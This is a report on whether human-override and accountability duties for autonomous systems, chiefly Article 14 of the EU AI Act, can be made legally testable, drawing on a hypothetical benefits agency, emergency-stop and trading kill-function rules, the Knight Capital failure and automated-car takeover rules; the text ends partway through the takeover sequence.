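# Human override and accountability duties for autonomous systems, and whether the law can test them

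## What the three demands mean and what makes a duty testable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts or decides without a person directing each step. Examples include welfare software that suspends payments, trading programs, self-driving vehicles, some weapons, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since about 2019, governments, engineers and ethics panels have made three demands of such systems: that they act in line with human values, that some person or organisation answers for their decisions, and that a person can override them, meaning replace the system's output or action with their own. Few people object to these demands, but it is hard for an inspector to decide whether a particular company, with a particular system, has met them.

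### From ethics codes to law

All three demands appear in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations that IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published in 2019. IEEE wanted systems that "provably" align with society's well-being and improve it, but conceded that coding human rights directly into a system may be difficult or impossible. For accountability, it wanted an "unambiguous rationale" for every decision and a register that would always show who is legally responsible for a system. Under the heading of competence, it recommended that makers provide for human override and that organisations running the systems write down when an operator might need it.

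IEEE's committees asked for new transparency standards with "measurable, testable levels" so that assessors could judge compliance objectively, and IEEE started work on one. The principle that deals with override contains no similar request.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group the Commission appointed, set out seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, and the last is accountability. The others include privacy, fairness and societal well-being, which cover much of what others call alignment. The guidelines came with an assessment list, which the group piloted in the second half of 2019 and reissued as a finished checklist in July 2020. The checklist is a self-assessment that the system's developer or user completes, and nobody else has to review it.

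Six weeks after the guidelines, the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under it, those who build or operate AI should be accountable for its proper functioning according to their role. They should also ensure traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was working at a given time. A revision in May 2024 added the first explicit wording on override, under which people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Most of these clauses carry a qualifier such as "as appropriate" or "consistent with the state of the art", and OECD recommendations are not legally binding.

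In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) criticised guidelines of this sort for relying on high-level statements and offering no clear criteria for assessing a system. Their example was "human oversight", a phrase that readers interpret in different ways.

The European Union then made part of this material binding in the AI Act of 2024. Under the text that the Council of the EU published, the common rules for high-risk systems (those that can significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance in education, policing or public services) should take the 2019 guidelines into account. The guidelines' own seven principles remain non-binding, as the EU AI Act's *Recital 27* makes clear. Of the three demands, only override has its own article, Article 14 on human oversight. Accountability is split into separate duties to manage risk, document the system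 and keep records. Alignment has no article, but it is reflected in the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and in narrower duties about data and bias.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the duties for listed uses, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028.

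### An example: the benefits agency

Suppose a national benefits agency buys software to find claimants who may no longer be eligible. Every day the software flags 1,000 payments for suspension, and 50 of the flags are wrong. Four reviewers each spend seven hours a day on the flagged cases, which gives them about 100 seconds per case to open the file, read it, and agree or disagree. Each reviewer handles 250 cases a day, and in an average of twelve or thirteen of them, a person will lose money by mistake if the reviewer agrees with the flag.

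The firm that puts the software on the market under its own name is the provider. The agency, which uses it, is the deployer. A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets its legal requirements before it is sold or used. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that most providers of high-risk systems may do this assessment themselves if they keep extensive documentation, while an outside body must assess some systems. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets published criteria. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a finding. Auditors can carry one out long after the software has gone into use.

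### The four parts of a testable duty

A duty is legally testable when it names an observable property, a procedure for checking it and a threshold between pass and fail. It also needs an assessor with access to the evidence and the power to act on the result. Competent assessors with the same evidence should then reach the same verdict.

The duty "The agency shall oversee its software effectively" is not testable because it specifies no property, procedure or threshold. A testable replacement might read: "The reviewers shall reverse at least 80 per cent of wrong flags. Each month an inspectorate shall re-examine 400 randomly drawn flagged cases, and it may halt the suspensions if the reviewers fall short."

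Even this needs work, because the sample is small. If one flag in twenty is wrong, 400 cases will contain about 20 wrong flags, and the reviewers pass if they reversed at least 16 of them. But a team that catches 80 per cent in the long run would, by chance, score 15 or fewer out of 20 in about 37 per cent of months. The drafter has to ask for a bigger sample or allow a margin. Someone also has to define a wrong flag and justify setting the figure at 80 per cent rather than 95, which statistics alone cannot do.

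Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find the same difficulty in the AI Act's demand for an "appropriate level of accuracy". They give the example of a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that answered "no melanoma" to every picture could score about as well. The agency's reviewers could likewise approve every flag and be right 95 per cent of the time, without catching any of the wrong ones. To make the accuracy duty testable, someone must choose the metrics, weigh them against each other, decide which data to measure them on, and set the threshold. Each choice determines which errors matter and who is harmed by them. The EU relies on harmonised standards to address this. These are European technical standards, and once the EU's Official Journal cites one, the law presumes that anyone who follows it complies. Uberti-Bona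 Marin and colleagues expect these standards to settle procedure but leave the value judgements to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies.

Other researchers have started to develop the missing procedures. According to *MARLA* (2026), every obligation has to become a test specification or procedure that someone carries out and documents, which requires legal, technical and domain expertise. If each operator does this translation alone, the results are hard to compare. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the Act's requirements onto checks. One of its checks for oversight is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which, as worded, only restates the duty. Software tools that help companies find out which parts of the Act apply to them have a similar gap. Many stop at the point where compliance starts to need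 evidence, and only four of those in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) covered record-keeping.

A duty can also be testable but worth very little. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine a checklist on which an auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that the supervisor knows about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two auditors would agree that the button exists, but they wouldn't learn whether the supervisor catches mistakes. Testing supervisors on the system and counting the mistakes they catch would measure the right thing, but it takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

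The 2019 codes had no assessor with the power to act. Methnani and colleagues list five kinds of accountability: legal (courts), professional (bodies that enforce codes of conduct), political (elected representatives), administrative (independent auditors and supervisors) and social (the public and campaign groups, who can organise a boycott but cannot impose sanctions directly). A voluntary code relies mostly on professional and social pressure. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk requirements.

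### Rules, open standards and the courts

Courts have long enforced duties that would fail this definition. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, but no statute spells out what that means on a wet road, so a judge decides after a crash. Lawyers call this kind of duty a standard. A duty whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, such as a speed limit, is called a rule. Engineers use "standard" for their technical documents, so "open standard" is a clearer name for the legal kind.

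Rules are easy to apply but also easy to evade. The international regime on missile exports puts a complete missile in its strictest category if it can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. An exporter can therefore tell whether a missile falls in that category, but also knows that a slightly smaller one would not. Lawmakers end up revising the figures repeatedly. An open standard is harder to evade, but nobody can be sure what it requires until a court has ruled.

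American competition law moves from an open standard to a fixed rule once judges have seen enough cases to know what the rule should contain. Judges assess most agreements that restrain trade under a "rule of reason", which is an open standard despite its name, by looking at the particular practice's effect on competition. The Supreme Court accepts a flat ban only for practices that would almost always restrict competition, and, in a passage that a Mercatus Center paper quotes, only "after courts have had considerable experience" with them.

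So a court can still enforce an oversight duty that has no threshold. A court reviewing the benefits agency could hear evidence about the files, the error rate and the 100 seconds, and hold that nobody can exercise oversight at that speed. But it cannot tell the agency beforehand how many reviewers to hire.

The AI Act has no such stock of cases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law on its accuracy requirement, and the duties themselves are a year or more away. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whether the human fallback is real will be settled by contract, if at all. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that the company writes after the event, and that small firms with no compliance department will not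 know whether they comply. That worry is compatible with the antitrust experience. Judges can define an open-ended duty, but only if cases reach them and they have better evidence than the deployer's own account.

### A person at the gate and a person at the switch

Whoever checks for human involvement also needs to know what the human is there to do. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by how they causally affect the process. A person is "in the loop" if the process can produce no output without them, and "on the loop" if it runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the output. On a well-known scale of automation, a computer that acts only if the human approves sits one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto, but Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind.

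The agency could require a reviewer to click "approve" before any payment stops (a gate), or it could let the suspensions take effect at the end of the day unless a reviewer cancels them (a switch).

If the reviewers at the gate, with 250 files each to clear, approve everything, all 50 wrong suspensions go through, as they would if the software needed no approval. The humans are still in the loop, because no suspension takes effect without a reviewer's click. On its face the arrangement might even satisfy EU data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but it contains no oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They admit that "substantially" has no agreed threshold, because no ground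 truth exists for "safe enough". Methnani and colleagues had already argued that a person's presence does not prove control, since the person may lack the information or the means to change anything. They drew on the debate over weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from.

A switch can work better than a gate because reviewers no longer have to open every file. They could pick 100 cases and spend nearly 17 minutes on each. But if they pick at random, those cases will contain only about five of the 50 mistakes, however carefully they read. The extra time helps only if they have some way to tell which cases are likely to contain mistakes.

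Baum and Laux go further and make the switch part of the definition of oversight, which in their view always means standing outside the chain of decision. The AI Act's oversight article does not fit this definition neatly, because it contains a gate. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately verified it. Baum and Laux can reply that they allow one person to hold both roles, though they warn that someone who must act for the process to run is a component of it and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. Their remedy is to add another person further back. In the agency, that could be a manager who reads the weekly totals and notices that the reviewers have approved every flag, although one in twenty is wrong.

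Such a manager works after the fact and can change only future decisions. Baum and Laux also describe control in advance, where a person sets limits on what the system may do and revises them based on how it behaves. A driver cannot react faster than a car's automatic emergency brake, for example, but can adjust how sensitive it is. Baum and Laux think control in advance may still work for AI agents, which may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise live. The agency could set a standing limit that the software may never suspend a disability payment, regardless of how much the reviewers have time to read.

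## Writing a requirement that can be passed or failed

A test of the EU's oversight duty has to start from the wording of Article 14. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act left all five unchanged.

### Article 14 clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in, where technically feasible, or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

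Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 adds the double check on biometric matches. The table sorts these requirements by how an inspector could check them, using the benefits agency as the example.

| Demand in Article 14 | Kind of check | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| A list of oversight measures and who carries them out (3) | Inspection | Read the provider's instructions |
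| A way to disregard, override or reverse an output (4d) | Inspection | Cancel a flag from a reviewer's account |
| A stop button or similar procedure (4e) | Inspection | Press it |
| Two separate confirmations of a biometric match (5) | Inspection | Does not apply |
| Overseers understand the system's limits and can detect anomalies (4a) | Experiment | Give reviewers a batch of flags with a known fault |
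| Overseers interpret outputs correctly (4c) | Experiment | Ask reviewers what a risk score means and mark the answers |
| Overseers "remain aware" of automation bias (4b) | No agreed measure | A quiz or planted mistakes, as stand-ins |
| Oversight is effective, commensurate and minimises risk (1–3) | No agreed measure | Someone has to choose a threshold |

Even the requirements in the inspection rows can be difficult to check. The stop procedure has to halt the system "in a safe state", meaning that the stopped system causes no unacceptable harm. An inspector can see the agency's software stop, but still has to find out what happens to the people it had already flagged that day.

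The awareness clause is harder to test. A tester could ask reviewers to explain automation bias, or could plant known mistakes among real cases (seeded errors) and count how many the reviewers catch. The two tests can give different results, because a reviewer might explain the bias perfectly and still approve every wrong flag, while a naturally suspicious colleague who has never heard the term catches them all. Neither test measures whether someone "remains" aware during ordinary work. Seeded errors are clearly the better substitute for the claimant, who gets paid when a reviewer catches a wrong flag.

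Paragraph 4 also requires the provider only to enable people to do these things, not to ensure that they do them. On a narrow reading, the provider complies if a diligent reviewer with enough time could interpret and override the flags, even though the agency's reviewers have 100 seconds per case. Any experiment therefore has to specify who takes part and under what workload, because the agency's staff might fail a test that the provider's own testers would pass in a quiet room.

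In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, which discusses the text before its adoption, Griesel and Matschak (2025) find it unclear how anyone can meet such intensive requirements in software meant to save money by deciding autonomously. To spend 17 minutes on each of its 1,000 daily flags, the agency would need about 40 reviewers instead of four, and it might save more by not using the software.

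They also trace proportionality back to the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines, which treated oversight as one safeguard among several. On that view, intensive testing of the software can make up for weaker supervision. That makes sense as engineering, but it means no fixed number of reviewers is enough for every system. Four reviewers might be enough for thoroughly tested software but far too few for untested software.

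### What a European standard may contain

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that draft the harmonised standards, are responsible for making Article 14 more precise. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks them, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods of assessing compliance. The request is fairly detailed on accuracy, requiring standards that make providers select, declare and reliably measure their metrics. Its section on human oversight is two sentences long and asks for specifications that cover all elements of Article 14. Another part of the request refers readers to those two sentences for requirements on sector-specific oversight rules, but they contain no such requirements.

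*Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, guidance from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, allows a harmonised standard to contain only requirements that someone can verify objectively. It bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, and drafters may not simply repeat the legal text as a requirement. A clause calling for "effective" or "commensurate" oversight would break both rules, because it would be subjective and would repeat the legal text.

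Drafters also may not set requirements for a company's competence or resources in place of requirements for the product's design and properties. This makes oversight requirements harder to write, because oversight depends heavily on staffing and skill. A drafter can't easily write "the agency shall employ eight reviewers" and has to address the same concern through a property of the software, such as a limit on how many flags it may send to one reviewer in an hour.

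### The draft oversight standard

In February 2026, oversight was still part of a longer draft that also covered logging and transparency, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN sells the draft, but the free table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how the drafters have divided up the article.

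The first headings cover risk, starting with the provider's risk scenarios and then "reaction timeframe". The timeframe heading may be the most useful addition, because Article 14 sets no time limit. If a wrong suspension starts to hurt a claimant when the rent falls due three days later, an inspector can compare those three days with the time the agency takes to restore a payment. Other headings in this part deal with overload and with systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

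The draft then distinguishes three kinds of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. At the agency, these could be a monthly re-examination of closed cases, a warning when the number of flags suddenly doubles, and a supervisor who watches the live queue. Each would leave different evidence. For example, an inspector would look at what corrections followed the monthly review, and at how long the supervisor took to respond to the warning.

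Automation bias has separate headings for awareness and testing, so the drafters do not treat telling people about the bias as enough. But both headings are on a single page, which also contains the start of the next topic. The clauses on remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26, although the Act is already precise on that subject.

Finally, the draft treats disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition" as separate functions. In the ordinary sense of the words, a reviewer disregards a flag by deciding the case without it, overrides it by replacing "suspend" with "pay", and reverses it by restoring a payment that the software has already stopped. A safe state transition is a controlled halt. Software can easily have some of these functions and lack others. If the agency's reviewers can cancel a flag before payday but cannot restore a payment afterwards, a single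 tick next to "override available" would hide the missing function.

The draft is unlikely to contain a pass mark for benefits reviewers. According to the comment page for the *AI trustworthiness framework* from BSI, the British standards body, the draft covers no particular sector and is aimed mainly at organisations that put systems on the market or into service. Deployers have their own tasks under the Act, which VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists as following the instructions for use, carrying out the oversight measures, checking that input data are suitable, and suspending use when risks arise. The draft has headings on conditions for measures that a provider leaves to the deployer and on limits to the remaining risk.

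These headings may still change. ETUC reports that a related draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its vote in January 2026.

The international document ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is further from a pass-or-fail test, because it offers recommendations that can help a company organise its oversight, not requirements that the company could fail. It reached the draft stage in November 2025, and its ballot closed in February 2026. ISO/IEC describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring for organisations of all types, and says it extends an earlier technical specification.

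### Design, performance, process or argument

A drafter can make the agency's duty more precise in several ways, and the choice determines what the inspector will be looking at.

The simplest way to write a testable requirement is to prescribe a design: "The review screen shall have a button that cancels the flag." Anyone can easily check this. Griesel and Matschak list several designs that the Commission considered in its 2020 White Paper on AI. A human might have to approve an output before it took effect, or review it afterwards. Someone might monitor the system live and be able to disable it, or the system might have built-in limits at which it handed over to a person. Article 14 keeps live intervention as a general duty but requires prior approval only for biometric matches. This is understandable, because an emergency brake would be useless if a person had to approve it first.

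A required performance level, such as the earlier example's rule that reviewers must reverse 80 per cent of wrong flags, lets the agency choose how to meet it. The agency may hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or improve the screen. But a figure that suits benefits decisions may make no sense in a hospital.

Process duties avoid this by requiring the provider to identify the risks, work out how quickly people must react, choose measures, and write down the reasons. The first part of prEN 18229-3 appears, from its headings, to follow this pattern. An inspector can confirm that the provider took each step, and the method suits a standard that has to cover every sector. But a provider can follow all the steps carefully and still end up with reviewers who miss most mistakes.

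The drafter can also ask the provider for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This works for unusual systems that no standard covers, but it leaves the most to the assessor's judgment, so two competent assessors may well disagree. If the provider may write the argument after choosing the cheapest arrangement, the argument can become the kind of after-the-event justification that Langer and colleagues warned about. The drafter can at least make that harder by requiring the provider to state, before any testing, which results would defeat the argument.

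A law can combine these forms. For the agency, a design rule is enough to require that an override exist, but the law needs a performance level to require that it work reliably. A process duty might cover how the agency assigns cases to reviewers.

### Marking how far a duty can be verified

Vehicle regulators have a useful drafting habit here. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs the approval of systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises and stays responsible. Its introduction assigns a meaning to three verbal forms:

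- "The system shall" introduces a requirement that the system must always meet, including in every relevant test.
- "The system shall aim to" introduces one that it should generally meet, although circumstances or outside disturbances may sometimes prevent it.
- "The system shall be designed to" introduces one that is hard to verify from performance, so the assessor examines the design, for example the control strategy.

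An assessor can tell from a requirement's verb what sort of evidence to ask for. The evidence comes from an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer's monitoring of vehicles in service.

UNECE also acknowledges the limits of these methods. The system monitors physical signs that the driver has disengaged, such as hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, but it cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. The manufacturer must supply educational materials, but neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand them. Article 14 requires much the same mental states, understanding and awareness, but includes no statement of these limits.

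Article 14 of the AI Act also uses two of the three phrases, or close variants. Systems "shall be designed and developed in such a way" that people can oversee them, and oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risk. But the Act gives these verbs no special meaning, so a reader cannot tell whether a single failure of oversight is a breach, an expected exception or a reason to look at the design.

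The agency could borrow the vehicle regulators' convention. Its software *shall* pay a claimant whose flag a reviewer has cancelled. It *shall aim to* show the most doubtful flags first, since no ranking will always be right. It *shall be designed to* discourage reviewers from approving cases in bulk. Under *shall aim to*, a company could excuse any number of failures by saying that it had tried, unless the drafter sets a maximum failure rate.

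### Checklists and experiments

Most compliance methods proposed so far for Article 14 involve no experiment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* distinguishes controls, such as governance arrangements and documents, from tests of how a system behaves. It lists seven methods for human agency and oversight, and all seven are controls, including the one for confirming that a person can take over at any time. Three of them concern users' consent, preferences and opt-outs, which have little to do with supervising a running system. For robustness, five of the seven methods are tests.

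Langer and colleagues think future compliance testing will fall between simple checklists and full experiments. Checklists are cheap and familiar, because auditors already use them for conventional software. But auditors may tick every box for oversight that doesn't work, and the researchers see no natural end to the list. A drafter could add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, each in more or less detail. It is also unclear how often auditors should repeat the check, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new one.

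In the experiments they describe, overseers supervise a system for a set time while testers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should. Testers can also compare two arrangements, such as two ways of explaining an output, to see which helps more. Unlike a checklist, this provides evidence of how well oversight works and how to improve it.

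One objection to testing is its cost, which recurs because a software update or a change of staff may make the old results obsolete. A single study may also not be reliable enough, so regulators might need to combine findings from many. Langer and colleagues add the deeper problem that fairness has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. Where people disagree about whether an output was unfair, the tester has no agreed correct answer against which to judge the overseer's decision.

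They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are not clear enough. The order is sensible, but unclear results look like a weak trigger for the experiment. The benefits agency has a cancel button, trained reviewers and a slide about automation bias, so it would pass every item on the checklist and never reach the experiment. A better trigger would be something outside the paperwork, such as the severity of the possible harm or a month in which the reviewers reversed no decisions.

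Spain's AI supervisory agency has proposed something in between. In a non-binding guide for companies waiting for the European standards, AESIA (2025) recommends building a "forced error mode" into the system to test its users' judgement and possible overconfidence. In one of the guide's two running examples, an automatic aid-granting system, the agency granting the aid could use this mode to run small tests regularly without hiring a research team. The guide gives no pass mark for the forced errors. It is less specific about override and stopping, which it treats as decisive for the level of oversight. For both, it proposes a governance arrangement with a human in or on the loop.

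### How many trials are enough

Once a clause calls for a test, it has to say how many times to run it. Suppose that an override fails in a share *p* of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that chance is 5 per cent or less, an unbroken run of successes rules out a failure rate of *p* or more at 95 per cent confidence. The condition is

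(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

An inspector who presses a stop button once and sees it work learns almost nothing about how often it fails. Ruling out a failure rate of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 trials without a failure, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. Ruling out 5 per cent takes 59 trials, 1 per cent takes 299, and 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. For small rates, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate.

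The rule protects the public more than the maker. A system that fails once in 200 attempts has half the failure rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a system would need a true failure rate of around one in 2,800. A drafter who finds this too harsh can allow one failure and raise the number of trials to 473, which gives the same assurance about the 1 per cent limit. The drafter must decide whether to allow that failure before seeing the results.

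Independence is the condition testers break most easily. If one person cancels the same flag 299 times on a quiet morning, the result is weak evidence of how other reviewers would perform, or how anyone would perform at the end of the month, when the payment system is busiest. The trials have to cover the conditions in which the duty applies.

### "Staff can override the system" as a test clause

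In the sentence "staff can override the system", the word "can" might mean that a button exists, that reviewers have permission to use it, that they have time to, or that the claimant gets the money afterwards. A full clause for the benefits agency has to cover each of these:

1. When a reviewer decides that a flagged payment should continue, the software shall accept the decision without anyone else's approval, and the agency shall pay the claimant in full on the usual date.
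2. Once a year, and after every update to the review screen or payment system, the inspectorate shall test this with 299 fictitious claims that pay into its own account. It shall distribute them at random among all reviewers and over 20 working days, including a month end. The reviewers shall keep their normal caseload.
3. Each fictitious file shall contain a note telling the reviewer that the flag is wrong. A trial succeeds if the reviewer enters the override within 100 seconds of opening the file, the full payment arrives on the usual date, and the software does not flag the same payment again on the same facts.
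4. The agency passes if all 299 trials succeed. An interrupted trial counts as a failure.
5. The agency shall give the inspectorate the logs and payment records for every trial. If it fails, it shall suspend no payments on the basis of a flag until it has corrected the cause and passed a complete new test.

The test requires only a little over eight hours of reviewing time, at 100 seconds for each of the 299 files, spread over four people and a month. A fault in one reviewer's account would affect about 75 trials, so the test would almost certainly reveal it. The test could miss a fault that occurs only during the annual adjustment of benefit rates.

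The 1 per cent limit is a value judgement. Even if the reviewers caught all 50 wrong flags every day, one claimant would still lose a payment every second day at a 1 per cent failure rate. With 29 trials, the inspectorate could rule out only failure rates of 10 per cent or more, and a 10 per cent rate would affect five claimants a day. Without the duty to correct the cause of a failure before a new test, an agency could keep trying until it passed by chance. With a true failure rate of 1 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing each test and about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten.

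The note tells reviewers that the flag is wrong, so this clause does not test whether they would have noticed the error themselves. The agency also needs the clause on reversing 80 per cent of wrong flags, with its own test. The tests are separate because a broken payment link and an inattentive reviewer need different remedies, and a combined score would not show which problem the agency had.

A harmonised standard could not include the override clause as it stands, because CEN-CENELEC bars standards from placing such duties on the deployer or imposing an outside assessment. It could include the provider's part of the clause, which requires the software to accept an override, pass it to the payment system, take no further action against the claimant and record each step. Legislation would have to set the reviewers' caseload and provide for the inspectorate's visits and its power to halt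 suspensions, unless the agency agreed to these terms in a contract.

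## Testing the stop and override functions

Override is easier to test than alignment or accountability because the result is visible. When someone presses a saw's stop button, the blade either stops or keeps turning. Nobody can check a system's values that way, and working out who is accountable for a decision usually requires argument. Regulators of machinery, share trading and cars have worked on stop functions for years, and their rules settle points that Article 14 leaves open, such as how long a system may take to stop and whether it may restart by itself.

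### Emergency stops on machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, which Schneider Electric calls an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on afterward, as in a normal production pause. According to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, with the choice based on a risk assessment.

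A companion standard, ISO 13850, describes how the emergency stop must behave. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a single human action triggers the stop, which stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. People standing at a stop button must be able to identify its "span of control", the machine or part of a machine that it stops. The original wording from ISO (1996) already required the stop to override all other functions in every operating mode.

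Most of these requirements can be tested directly. The inspector runs the machine in each mode, presses the button, checks that everything within the marked span stops, then resets the button and checks that nothing moves. The clause IDEC, a switch manufacturer, quotes from the 2015 edition is harder to test, because it requires the function to be available and operational "at all times". No number of presses can prove that, so the tester has to set a maximum failure rate and run enough trials to support the claim that the function meets it.

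The override clause for the benefits agency already has a no-restart rule like this. Once a reviewer cancels a flag, the software may not raise it again on the same facts.

### The kill function in trading

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders (offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted). Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) calls this "kill functionality". A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel specific orders without cancelling all of them.

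*Kill functionality* (2017), from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, addresses whether a firm needs one button for all its systems. It describes the duty by its result, which is the ability to withdraw any or all outstanding orders immediately from any or all venues.

The regulation requires a firm to test once a year whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy traffic. The firm must test them at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. The test must not affect the live system. These requirements are far more specific than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act, but they have gaps. The regulation gives no unit of time for the "highest number" of messages, so a firm might use its busiest day when its busiest second would be the harder test.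 It also puts no figure on "immediately", although it requires the firm's monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds.

Cancelling orders does not stop the program that sends them, and if it keeps running, new orders replace the cancelled ones. A separate article therefore requires the firm to be able to shut down the algorithm or trading system without creating disorderly trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have their own kill function, which they use in cases such as when a member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its orders. This gives the firm a backup that does not depend on its own system.

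### What happened at Knight Capital

These rules followed an expensive failure that showed the risk of trading without them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

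In the preceding days, a technician had copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never retested the old function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without checking whether customers' orders were already complete.

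While processing 212 customer orders, the program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second, or $10 million a minute. The cost varied from second to second, since Knight realised the loss on the positions as a whole, but the average gives a fair idea of what a slow decision cost.

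Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or any automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the opening, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

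The staff then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the program when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. It also found no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

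Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case, about as much as it had lost in an average 70 seconds of the malfunction. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. That rule is largely an open standard, since it requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The case showed that a regulator can enforce such a standard after a disaster. But Knight's compliance staff had concluded beforehand that its controls satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order program failed.

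### Takeover and override in automated cars

The rules for automated lane keeping give specific figures for much of what the trading rules leave vague. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), such a system may steer, brake and accelerate on its own at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver may do other things but must be available to take over. The regulation has applied since January 2021, and the figures here come from the version that took effect in January 2023.

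When the car reaches a situation that it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning, together with a sound or a vibration, and keeps driving.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it escalates the warning. Unless the car is standing still, the warning must now include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
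3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
4. The car then stays where it is until someone moves it manually, and the system remains off until the next engine start.

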